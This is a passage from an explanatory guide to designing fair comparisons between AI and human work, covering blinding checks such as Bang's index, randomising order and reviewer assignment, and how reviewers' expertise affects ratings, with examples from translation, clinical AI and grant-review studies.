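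Detection studies make blinding look less effective than it is, because their participants are trying to identify the source. A reviewer who is busy checking a drug dose may not think about the source at all. In a small study that Ramos includes, people who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for people who were not warned. This is another reason to avoid mentioning that a machine is involved.

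### Two evaluations with imperfect blinding

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of AI output with professional work, covering 44 occupations from law to nursing. People with an average of 14 years' experience turned their real work into its 1,320 tasks. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts from the same occupation received the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each of the seven models attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human professional's work.

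The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames, but they note that experts may still have recognised the models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers left these clues in to preserve the original outputs.

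The note doesn't show how often experts recognised a model, or whether recognising it changed their choices. An expert who dislikes AI might have marked down a good spreadsheet, which would make 47.6% too low, and one who admires a particular model might have done the opposite. The 71% agreement can't settle whether this happened, because two experts who both recognise and resent a machine's work will agree more often. A failure of blinding can therefore make the ratings look more reliable.

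Reducing everything to plain text would have hidden the source better, but it would also have removed part of the work the experts were there to judge. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, and a client who pays for a slide deck cares about both.

Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, worked out which way a failure of blinding would shift the results. The study compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters translating spoken English into Chinese as the speaker talked. The sources were a prepared speech by a former British prime minister and an unscripted interview. Two experienced interpreters counted errors, with five minor errors equal to one major one. The strongest system beat 22 and 21 of the 26 people on the two halves of the speech, but only three and six on the two halves of the interview.

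The raters scored the machines from coded transcripts, and each set mixed five machine transcripts with five human ones. Ding doubts that this fully hid the source, especially in the interview, where the systems' mistakes gave them away. When the speaker said of AI progress that "that march has just been constant", four of the five systems but none of the 26 people translated "march" as the month.

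If the raters were stricter whenever they suspected a machine, the systems deserved better scores than they got, so this bias would not explain their strong result on the speech. But the raters could recognise machines more easily in the interview, so the extra strictness would have fallen mostly there and exaggerated the difference between the speech and the interview. That difference is the study's central finding, and Ding was one of the two raters.

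Harsher rating of machines is unlikely to explain the whole difference. On the first half of the interview, the strongest system had 14.4 major-equivalent errors against an average of 7.9 for the professionals, and many of them were plain mistranslations that a lenient rater would also have counted. Ding's reasoning also depends on the raters being harsher to machines. If they expected little of a machine and forgave more, both conclusions would reverse. Ding's reasoning is still more useful than a general warning that blinding may have failed, because readers can see from it which result to trust less.

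"March" also shows a limit of blinding. The mistake reveals the source, but it is also a real fault, so no honest procedure could hide it from reviewers whose job is to find faults. Blinding fails most easily when a system makes kinds of mistakes that people don't.

### Asking reviewers to guess

A *blinding check* tests whether reviewers could tell the source, usually by asking them to guess it for each suggestion. The options are normally "AI", "human" and "don't know". One common way to summarise the answers is Bang's index, which the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues introduced in 2004 for clinical trials:

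Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

Suppose a panel gives 60 answers about AI suggestions, of which 36 are "AI", 12 are "human" and 12 are "don't know". The index is (36 − 12) ÷ 60, or 0.40. A value of 1 means every answer was a correct guess. A value of 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, as they would if reviewers tossed a coin or always answered "don't know". A negative value means more guesses were wrong than right, so reviewers tended to take the AI's suggestions for human ones. The panel's 0.40 is above both cutoffs for acceptable blinding, 0.2 and the less strict 0.3, that Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) give in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, though they call these cutoffs ad hoc.

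The index describes one source at a time, so it must be calculated separately for the human suggestions. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Suggestions | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Don't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 36 | 12 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Human, if reviewers can tell | 12 | 36 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Human, if reviewers suspect everything | 36 | 12 | 12 | −0.40 |

If the last row is the true one, reviewers guessed "AI" equally often for both sources, so they can't tell them apart, even though the index for the AI suggestions alone looks like a failure of blinding. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss an acupuncture trial with a similar result. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that they had received it, but so did 19 of the 21 who had a sham version.

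Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, therefore propose a single number, which is the share of one group that people guess received a given treatment minus the same share for the other group. They prefer not to offer "don't know" as an answer, but where it is offered they split those answers equally. The index is 42/60 − 18/60, or 0.40, for the reviewers who can tell, and 42/60 − 42/60, or 0, for the suspicious ones.

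This difference also gives a rough idea of how much the guesses could distort the comparison. Suppose labeling a suggestion "AI" rather than "human" lowers its rating by 0.5 points, and a reviewer's own belief has the same effect as a label. Reviewers who can tell the source would then add about 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.2 points, to the gap between the sources. The suspicious reviewers would add nothing, because their suspicion lowers both averages equally.

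"Don't know" answers are hard to interpret because people use them differently. In a heart trial that Petroff and colleagues describe, 29% of patients at one hospital chose "don't know" and 72% at another, apparently because of how staff asked the question. A high share of these answers can also hide good detection. If reviewers recognise 15 of 100 AI suggestions with certainty and answer "don't know" for the rest, Bang's index is 0.15, which is low enough to count as successful blinding even under the stricter cutoff, although every guess was right.

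Bang's index was made for trial participants, who each guess once, about their own treatment. If five reviewers each guess the source of 60 suggestions, the 300 guesses aren't independent, so the usual confidence interval would be too narrow. An average can also hide one reviewer who recognises the source every time, so it makes sense to calculate the index for each reviewer as well as for the panel.

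Evaluations of medical AI have used blinding successfully. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (2023), cardiologists reviewed initial estimates of how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, made by either a specialist technician or an AI system. They guessed the source correctly for 1,130 scans and wrongly for 845, and were unsure about 1,520. The blinding index, on which 0 means guessing no better than chance, was below 0.1 for both sources. The cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the technicians', and recognition of the source is unlikely to explain that difference. Blinding was probably easier because a measurement has fewer stylistic clues to its source than a paragraph does.

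### Guesses that follow from the rating

A low score on a written suggestion can lead a reviewer to guess "AI", and a high score can lead them to guess "human". Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were made by people or AI, then named a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human the picture looked to everyone and how often that person answered "human". The difference was about the same for AI-made and human-made favourites.

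People in that test guessed the source of each picture before choosing a favourite, so they might have picked from the pictures they already thought were human. But the same pattern appeared in an earlier poetry experiment, where 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing its author. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that they answered "human". The AI poems had higher ratings, so liking a poem was a misleading clue to its author.

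People in that experiment rated poems they believed were written by a human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were written by AI. In two other groups, where the researchers had told participants who the author was, the human label raised ratings by 0.81 points. The first difference could arise because believing that a person wrote a poem raises its rating, as a label does, or because people who like a poem then decide that a person wrote it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that only an experiment that changes either the belief or the liking could show which explanation is right.

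Reviewers who guess "AI" whenever they gave a low score can make a blinding check misleading in either direction. If the system's suggestions are worse than the human ones, these reviewers can guess correctly, and the blinding index then suggests that blinding failed even though they noticed nothing about style. If the system's suggestions are better, the same habit produces wrong guesses, which can cancel out correct guesses that reviewers made from style. The index can then be near zero, which suggests that blinding worked, even though some reviewers recognised the source.

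Clinical trials have the same problem, since patients who feel better tend to guess that they got the real treatment. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients for their guess before the treatment can take effect. The equivalent here is to ask reviewers before they give a rating, as in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025). Senior radiologists guessed whether a junior colleague or an AI system had prepared each case before making their own diagnosis. They were right 407 times, wrong 378 times and uncertain 734 times. *Confidence without consensus?* (2026) used the same order for eight urologists who judged research abstracts.

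Asking reviewers to guess the source before they rate puts it in their minds just before the rating, as it did for Zhu and colleagues' workers. It also can't rule out that a quick impression of quality shapes the guess. A cleaner method is to have a second panel with similar experience guess the sources without rating anything, but this needs more specialists and shows only what the first panel *could* have recognised. If there is only one panel, the least bad choice is probably to ask for all the guesses after the last rating, ask for reasons too, and treat the index only as a warning. A reason such as "It called itself Grok" is good evidence of recognition, unlike "It wasn't very good".

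### Hiding the source better

The easiest way to hide the source is to remove names and make the layout uniform. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (2025) stripped the formatting from five AI systems' cancer advice and put it all in one font. None of the three specialists reported recognising a model, although this is weaker evidence that the blinding worked than a set of guesses about the source would be. Removing formatting does little harm to a two-line alert rule, but more to a treatment plan that is easier to follow with a table.

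Matching length takes more judgement. Telling a chatbot to be brief may remove padding, or it may remove the reasons a reviewer could have used to check a suggestion. Lengthening the human suggestions would mean adding words the experts didn't write. A word limit also changes the comparison slightly, because reviewers no longer see what the system normally writes. And as Moore and colleagues found, equal length may do little to hide the source.

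A more thorough method is to rewrite every suggestion in one style, either by hand or with a language model, as Si and colleagues did in an evaluation of research ideas. Russell and colleagues did not test this method, because they rewrote only the AI articles and compared them with unaltered human ones. Frequent users caught the paraphrased and disguised AI articles almost as easily as the originals. If the same model rewrites both sets, the words it overuses appear in both and no longer separate them. The remaining clues are in the content, such as vague advice, an invented drug, or a detail that only local staff would know.

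Rewriting may change the suggestion. One of the human suggestions for the Vanderbilt alerts was "Pregnant patients". A rewriter has to turn this into a sentence, and may add a verb, a condition or a reason that the expert never gave. The rewriter could also correct an error or drop a caveat. Somebody who isn't rating the suggestions should compare each rewritten version with the original, which could take nearly as long as the review. The ratings also reflect the rewriter's work as well as the original author's, so weak writers gain most and clarity scores lose most of their meaning. If a language model does the rewriting, reviewers may decide that everything came from AI, which is fair to both sources but could lower all the scores.

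Rewriting suits claims about ideas, such as whether an alert needs a particular exception, but not claims about finished work, because the wording and layout are part of what the user receives.

Ding also suggests showing raters only short excerpts, or choosing raters who have never seen machine output. Excerpts reveal less about the source, but they also hide errors that build up over a long passage, which were among the machines' main weaknesses in the interview. Reviewers with no experience of AI are becoming hard to find, and inexperienced reviewers still guess at the source. The non-users in Russell and colleagues' study mistook about half of the human writers for machines.

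When the source can't be hidden, researchers often ask reviewers to guess it and then compare the ratings by guess. Suppose the AI suggestions that reviewers took for human work average 4.5, and those they recognised as AI average 2. Reviewers with no prejudice against machines would produce the same gap if they guessed "human" for everything they had scored 4 or 5, so the gap doesn't show that they penalised AI work. Comparing AI with human suggestions only among those guessed to be human is no better, because it keeps the ones reviewers liked from each source and discards most of any real difference in quality.

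Comparing reviewers is safer than comparing guesses. Researchers can use a separate set of texts to test how well each reviewer spots AI writing, then compare how good and poor detectors rate the AI's suggestions relative to the human ones. If the gap between AI and human ratings is the same in both groups, recognition probably isn't causing it. This method needs a much larger panel than the usual five. Good detectors also tend to use AI a lot, so they may have other reasons to like or dislike what it writes.

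## Randomising the order and the assignment of suggestions

Blinding keeps reviewers from reacting to the source of a suggestion, but the order in which they see suggestions can still affect their ratings. A reviewer may read the first item on a page more carefully than the tenth, mark down a decent suggestion because it follows an excellent one, or stop reading closely after an hour. This biases a comparison if one source's suggestions tend to appear in more favourable positions. To prevent that, researchers randomise both the order of the suggestions and which reviewer sees each one.

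A *position effect* is a change in a rating caused by where a suggestion appears on the screen or in the sequence. *Carry-over* is the influence of one suggestion on the rating of a later one. In a *contrast effect*, a suggestion looks worse next to a good one or better next to a bad one. *Assimilation* is the opposite effect, in which a reviewer who has just given a high score rates the next item higher than they otherwise would.

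### How large these effects are

Position effects can be very large when people are in a hurry. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a tool that shows programmers two AI completions of their code, one above the other, and counts the one they accept as a vote. The order was random, but across 11,604 votes users chose the top completion 86% of the time. Accepting the top one took one key, while accepting the bottom one took two. Convenience may not be the whole reason, since users spent a median of six seconds even when they accepted the top completion, compared with nine when they accepted the bottom one.

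Random order stops this habit from favouring any model, but it doesn't recover the lost information. Suppose 72% of users accept the top completion without comparing, while the other 28% compare carefully and prefer model A to model B 70% of the time. The top completion then gets 86% of the votes, as in the real data, and model A gets 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 70%, or about 56%, so a clear preference looks slight. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reuses the Copilot Arena data but keeps only votes for the second completion, because users may have accepted the first with little comparison. In the invented example, this would recover the 70% figure but discard 86% of the votes.

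Other studies found much smaller position effects. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared AI answers in several languages, repeated 10% of its pairs with the two options swapped, and the human reviewers gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored up to four translations on one screen, and position made very little difference. These translators had to mark the errors in every translation, so they could hardly ignore the later ones, unlike the programmers, who were trying to get on with their work.

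Zouhar and colleagues also measured a contrast effect by comparing the scores a translation received when it was shown beside different translations. It scored about 0.5 points lower out of 100 when a stronger one was on the screen. This effect is small compared with the gap of at least 16 points between the best and worst sources, but not compared with the gap between the top two, which was less than a point.

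*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found that when online workers scored translations one after another, their scores tended to move towards the previous score. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher if the worker had just given a score in their top third rather than their bottom third. This difference probably overstates the effect, because it doesn't adjust for the quality of the second translation. After that adjustment, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 among reliable workers and by 0.19 among workers who had failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers, the effect faded over each batch of 100, perhaps because they were settling on how to use the scale.

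In two tasks with only two possible answers, Mathur and colleagues found the reverse: workers were less likely to give the same answer twice in a row. That could be a contrast effect, or the gambler's fallacy, where someone who has just answered "yes" several times feels that a "no" is due. Because the direction of the effect varies between tasks, researchers can't apply a standard correction.

Reviewers' behaviour may also change over a session. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, estimated that people were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. They suspect fatigue or boredom but couldn't confirm it from their data. Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three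 people cut their median time per tweet from about 20 seconds to under nine and increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, but they spent about as long on the tweets they agreed about as on those they didn't.

### Balancing the order

Suppose each reviewer sees one AI suggestion and one human suggestion for an alert. Both are worth 3.5 out of 5, but reviewers score whichever they see second 0.3 points higher. If the AI suggestion always comes second, it averages 3.8 against 3.5 for the human one, and the AI appears better only because of the order. If each source comes second half the time, both average 3.65.

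Balancing the order works only if coming second helps both sources equally. A long AI suggestion might explain an alert so well that the reviewer then sees the point of a two-word human suggestion, while reading the two-word suggestion first does little to clarify the AI one. If human suggestions gain 0.3 from coming second and AI suggestions gain 0.1, a balanced order still inflates the human average by 0.1 relative to the AI average. As a check, researchers can compare only the suggestions that reviewers saw first for each alert, since no other suggestion for that alert had influenced those ratings.

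*Counterbalancing* means arranging suggestions so that each source appears equally often in each position. The table shows a schedule for four reviewers and four alerts, with brackets around the source the reviewer sees first.

| Reviewer | First alert | Second alert | Third alert | Fourth alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vaccine (AI) | Nausea (AI) | Painkillers (human) | Bronchiolitis (human) |
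| 2 | Nausea (human) | Bronchiolitis (human) | Vaccine (AI) | Painkillers (AI) |
| 3 | Bronchiolitis (AI) | Painkillers (AI) | Nausea (human) | Vaccine (human) |
| 4 | Painkillers (human) | Vaccine (human) | Bronchiolitis (AI) | Nausea (AI) |

The AI suggestion comes first in half the cells of each row and column, and for two of the four reviewers on every alert. Each alert appears once in every column, so no alert is always reviewed at the end of the session, when reviewers are tired. Each alert also directly follows each of the other alerts once. The researchers should still assign reviewers to rows at random.

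Tossing a coin for each pair would be simpler, but chance often leaves small studies unbalanced. If four reviewers judge one pair each, the probability of an even split is only 3 in 8. A three-to-one split is more likely (1 in 2), and in the example above it creates a false gap of 0.15. The same source comes second for everyone with probability 1 in 8. With coin tosses, the typical false gap (one standard deviation) would be 0.075 for the 16 pairs in the table and 0.015 for 400 pairs. Copilot Arena could therefore rely on simple random order, but a panel of five should use a schedule. Longer lists are harder to balance exactly, so researchers often shuffle them instead, as Liu and colleagues did within each Vanderbilt alert.

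If each reviewer gets a separate random order, the errors caused by the preceding item mostly average out across reviewers. In the translation data that Mathur and colleagues analysed, every worker on a batch saw the same sequence. Averaging 15 workers reduced the 0.18 difference only to 0.12, because all 15 had just seen the same good or bad translation. Mathur and colleagues think the averages for whole systems were still fair, because the systems were randomly mixed, but the scores of individual translations were not. A shared order is therefore riskier for claims about the best suggestions than for claims about the average one.

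However, showing each annotator the texts in a different order can make agreement look worse. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones. Each annotator saw the texts in a different order, so effects like this may explain some of their disagreement. A shared order would probably have raised agreement but made the average scores less accurate, because the same contrasts would have pushed everyone's scores in the same direction.

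### Ways of showing suggestions

Reviewers who see one suggestion at a time judge it against their own standard, much as hospital staff would when a single proposal arrives. They will often catch a plain error but may miss an omission, because they have no fuller suggestion to compare it with. The source is also harder to recognise without a direct comparison, although someone who reads 60 suggestions in a row may still notice two styles.

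Showing suggestions side by side makes small differences easier to see. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites research in which comparing pairs made teachers' marking of student writing more consistent and accurate. But it also makes differences in style easier to see, so a reviewer who can't tell whether a single suggestion came from a machine may easily tell which of two did. If reviewers know that each pair contains exactly one machine-generated suggestion, a clue to the source of either suggestion identifies the source of both.

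Shuffling the positions of suggestions doesn't always hide their sources. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), reviewers saw four translations in columns, which the researchers shuffled so that nobody would associate a source with a particular column. The reviewers still sometimes recognised a source by its habits, such as leaving foreign names untranslated.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the two formats on the same material. The translators scored English-to-Japanese translations by nine AI systems and one professional, seeing one to four at a time. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three at a time, which cut the average time per paragraph from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two reviewers' scores from 20 points to 17. However, the reviewers also marked fewer errors per paragraph (1.5 instead of 1.9), so some of the saved time may have come from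 less thorough checking.

The format may also have affected the comparison between human and machine. The professional's translation ranked fifth, 4.9 points behind the best system, when reviewers saw one translation at a time, but third, 1.9 points behind, when they saw three together. Zouhar and colleagues don't test this change, so it could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to compare scores from studies that used different formats.

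A third option is to show suggestions from only one source for each case, as in the heart-scan trial described earlier. Reviewers can't compare the two sources directly, so there is no contrast effect within a case and less chance to recognise a style. But if the AI happens to get the easy cases, it will look better than it is, so researchers must assign sources to cases at random and use many cases. If they have only a few cases, they can show half the panel the AI's suggestions for each case and the other half the human ones. Several suggestions in a row from one source can still reveal the source, because repetition makes its habits easier to notice.

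### Who reviews what

Some reviewers are more generous than others, which can bias a comparison if they don't all rate the same suggestions. Suppose one of two reviewers rates everything 0.5 points higher than the other. If the generous reviewer rates three quarters of the AI suggestions and one quarter of the human ones, the AI gets a false lead of 0.25 points. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely in a big study. In a small one, it is safer to have each reviewer rate equal numbers of AI and human suggestions, preferably on the same cases.

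If every reviewer rates every suggestion, differences in how generously they rate cancel out exactly when suggestions are compared, and researchers can measure agreement on each one. But sessions are long, which increases fatigue and exposure to each source's style. If each reviewer rates only some of the suggestions, the same effort covers many more, but most get few ratings. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) used both arrangements in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*. Ten experts compared the same 200 pairs of crystals, which showed how far they agreed. In a separate set of 2,953 pairs, used to train an AI system, most pairs got a single vote because ten votes each would have cost too much.

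Assignment doesn't have to be completely random. If a question about heart failure needs a cardiologist, researchers can choose at random among cardiologists.

### A comparison of clinical AI tools

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used random assignment at several stages to compare OpenEvidence, an AI tool for physicians, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main set had 620 lightly reworded questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in June 2026, and 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons of the answers.

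Feng and colleagues gave each physician up to 18 randomly chosen questions from the physician's own specialty. For each question, the survey software drew two of the four systems at random and randomly labelled their answers A and B. Both answers had the same formatting, and the physicians didn't know which systems were in the study. They compared the answers on five criteria, using a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The researchers dropped 18 ratings that took under ten seconds.

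Physicians need citations to check an answer, but the systems cite different sources in different styles, which could reveal the vendor. So the researchers randomly assigned about two thirds of the physicians to see only text and one third to see text with citations. Each physician stayed in the same group throughout. The researchers decided in advance to use the text-only results for the main analysis.

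The table gives OpenEvidence's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Criterion | Text only | Text with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 59.7 |

OpenEvidence led in both groups, so recognition through citations can't be the only reason it won. But its lead was larger on every criterion when citations were visible. A larger lead makes sense for source quality and verifiability, which are hard to judge without seeing the sources. It is harder to explain for completeness, since a list of references doesn't make the text answer more of the question. Some physicians may have recognised OpenEvidence from its references, or good references may have improved their opinion of the whole answer. Random assignment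 makes the citations the likely cause of the larger lead, but it can't separate these two explanations. Asking both groups to guess the vendor would have helped to separate them.

Familiarity with the product may have mattered too. Across both groups, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 33.8 among physicians who had an account with it and 22.6 among those who didn't. Feng and colleagues couldn't randomly assign physicians to have accounts, so the gap might come from recognition, from habit, or from whatever made these physicians sign up.

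Random assignment also can't correct for who took part or where the questions came from. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the respondents, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 on questions from HealthBench, a public set. Feng and colleagues also discuss a study in which 12 physicians scored each answer in isolation and general-purpose models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. Scoring answers in isolation may have contributed to the different result, but we can't tell how much, because that study's questions came from a hospital-style business version of ChatGPT rather than OpenEvidence.

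### Checks for order effects in a materials study

Okabe and colleagues tested whether their randomisation and blinding had worked. They had trained an AI system on experts' choices so that it would propose crystals with flatter electronic bands, a feature linked to unusual magnetism and superconductivity. To see whether the training helped, one of the researchers acted as reviewer and compared charts of its crystals with charts of crystals from the original system, without knowing which system had produced which crystal.

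The software randomly put each crystal on the left or the right. Pairs that shared a crystal from the original system were far apart in the sequence, which limits carry-over. Some pairs came up twice without warning. Nobody looked at the results until all the votes were in. The reviewer preferred the trained system's crystal in 150 of the 231 pairs that were not ties (65%). Counting each tie as half a win reduces the share to 60.5%.

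Before each of their three evaluations, Okabe and colleagues registered checks for drift in the reviewer's choices over the session, preference for one side of the screen, and consistency on repeated pairs. They found no significant drift. One side received between 49% and 51% of the votes in each evaluation, and the reviewer made the same choice on all 47 repeated pairs.

Registering the checks matters because researchers who choose them afterwards can pick tests that their data pass. But passing these checks is weaker evidence than it sounds. The evaluation that produced the 65% had only 13 repeated pairs, and a reviewer who contradicted themselves a fifth of the time would still have about a 5% chance of judging all 13 consistently. The count also excludes any pair that the reviewer called a tie on either occasion, and reviewers are probably most likely to change their minds about those.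 The reviewer may also have remembered their earlier answers to some of the 13.

The check for side preference is more convincing, because it uses hundreds of votes and the random placement would have cancelled out a small preference anyway. None of the three checks can show whether the reviewer recognised the trained system's crystals, or whether other experts would have made the same choices. The closest evidence on whether experts agree is from the 200 pairs of existing crystals that ten experts judged, where any two of them agreed 86.5% of the time on average, but none of those crystals were the AI's proposals.

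## What reviewers already know about the material

Two reviewers who see the same unlabelled suggestions in the same order may rate them differently because of what they knew beforehand. For example, ChatGPT suggested that the Vanderbilt vaccine alert should cover more drugs that weaken the immune system. A transplant specialist would know which of these drugs matter. Someone who had maintained the alert for years would know which drugs the hospital's list already contained. Someone who uses chatbots every day would know that they sometimes invent drug names, and might look up "etanerfigut". All three could call themselves familiar with the task and mean different things by it.

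Subject knowledge helps a reviewer find errors and judge whether a plausible idea would work. It can also make them attached to their field's usual approach or keen to see the field do well.

*Familiarity with the material* comes from earlier contact with the specific case, for example through writing, reading or correcting the original suggestions. It can help a reviewer spot practical obstacles that are missing from any written description. But a reviewer who remembers the original solution may treat it as the right answer and mark down a different one that is just as good. They may also recognise a suggestion as a colleague's, in which case they are no longer blinded.

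Reviewers who are familiar with AI writing are more alert to its typical faults, such as invented references, but they can also more easily recognise when a text is AI-generated, as frequent ChatGPT users could in Russell and colleagues' study.

None of these is the same as confidence. The people in that study who didn't write with AI were quite sure of their answers but did little better than guessing. Familiarity also differs from a conflict of interest, which is a personal stake in the result. A shareholder in an AI company has a conflict of interest even if they have never read a medical alert. Li (2013), in a draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biomedical research, separates the two. Its rules stop an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, but allow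 reviewers who work on the same topic to do so, although they may also want the topic to receive more money.

### Grant reviewers and their own field

Studies of research funding provide some of the best evidence on subject knowledge, because a reviewer's publications show fairly precisely what they know. Two of the main ones seem to contradict each other.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition on hormone-related disease at a US medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators, only some of whom had published on these diseases. Each evaluator worked alone and scored 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The team assigned the proposals at random and hid the applicants' names. To measure how close a proposal was to an evaluator's own work,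 they compared its subject headings with those of the evaluator's publications.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. After adjusting for each proposal's general appeal and each evaluator's general generosity, the closest pairings scored 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, about half of the remaining standard deviation (1.7 points).

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults, because it takes more knowledge to see why an experiment wouldn't work than to see why a cure would be valuable. They considered whether specialists were marking down rivals instead, but scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the reviewer's own expertise, with no sudden drop for the very closest. Specialists were also no harsher towards close proposals that were highly novel, which would presumably have been the most threatening.

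The study can't show directly that the specialists' lower scores were more accurate, because nobody knew how good the proposals were. Using only the closest evaluators would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150. That is a large change, since two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places, but some of it is probably noise because each proposal would have fewer scores.

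In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied NIH committees and concluded that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The 2013 draft describes how Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

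Good scientists receive more citations, so simply comparing applicants by whether committee members had cited them would have confused favouritism with merit. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of *permanent* members, who have more influence than temporary ones. To measure an application's quality, she counted citations to articles that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review. The grant was unlikely to have paid for work that appeared so soon, so she could use this measure for rejected applications too.

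In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality would. But committees with such members were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimates that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

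Closeness lowered scores in one study and improved applicants' chances in the other. Both results can be right, because the conditions were very different. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them as a committee, which Boudreau and colleagues mention as possible reasons for the conflict. Citing somebody's work also suggests some respect for it, which sharing subject headings doesn't.

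For example, suppose a specialist's extra fault-finding takes 0.9 points off a proposal, and respect for a known applicant adds 1.2. The specialist would then score the proposal 0.9 points lower than an outsider would if the name were hidden, but 0.3 points higher if it were visible. Neither study tested this explanation, which would require showing specialists the same proposals with and without names.

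The low scores in Boudreau and colleagues' study and the better-informed committees in Li's may have the same cause. A reviewer who takes off points for real faults gives lower scores on average, but also separates good proposals from bad ones more accurately. Severity and accuracy are different properties, and a study can find a change in one without measuring the other.

Better information can also raise the funding rate without favouritism. Suppose half of the applications are worth 8 and half are worth 4, and a committee funds anything it expects to be worth at least 7. A reviewer who can't tell them apart expects 6 from each and recommends none, while a specialist recommends the half worth 8. Li's model allows for this, and she uses the quality measure to separate information from bias. Citations are an imperfect measure, though. If researchers in a circle tend to cite one another, an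 applicant the reviewers like may later collect more citations whether or not the work is better, which would make the reviewers look better informed than they were.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and followed the funded projects for at least five years. Scores from reviewers who knew the specific topic predicted publications, citations and wider attention, while scores from other reviewers didn't. The specialists' low scores were generally accurate, but their high scores were often far off, mostly because they overestimated proposals in their own area. Specialists seem to find real faults, as Boudreau and colleagues suggest, but also to overvalue some of the work in their field, as Li found.

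The foundation didn't assign reviewers at random, and only funded projects have results to compare with the scores. A proposal that a specialist disliked appears in the comparison only if it won funding anyway. Franzoni and colleagues correct for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about how reviewers' workload affects funding. They also found that reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions but didn't predict results any better. This suggests that a panel on vaccine alerts needs people who know about those alerts, even if they aren't the hospital's most eminent professors.

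Reviewers without subject knowledge distort a comparison between an AI system and people when they miss more of one source's faults than the other's, whereas equal severity toward both sources does not. Machine translation provides a well-documented example of this distortion.

### The claim of human parity in translation

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professionals did. They hired bilingual workers online, who saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation and scored the translation's accuracy from 0 to 100. The best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference, and they found none.

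The evaluation was careful by the standards of its field. It included deliberately damaged translations to catch workers who weren't paying attention, and Hassan and colleagues repeated it on several samples of text. They also released their data, which two other teams soon used to test whether the result depended on the reviewers, the context or the choice of texts.

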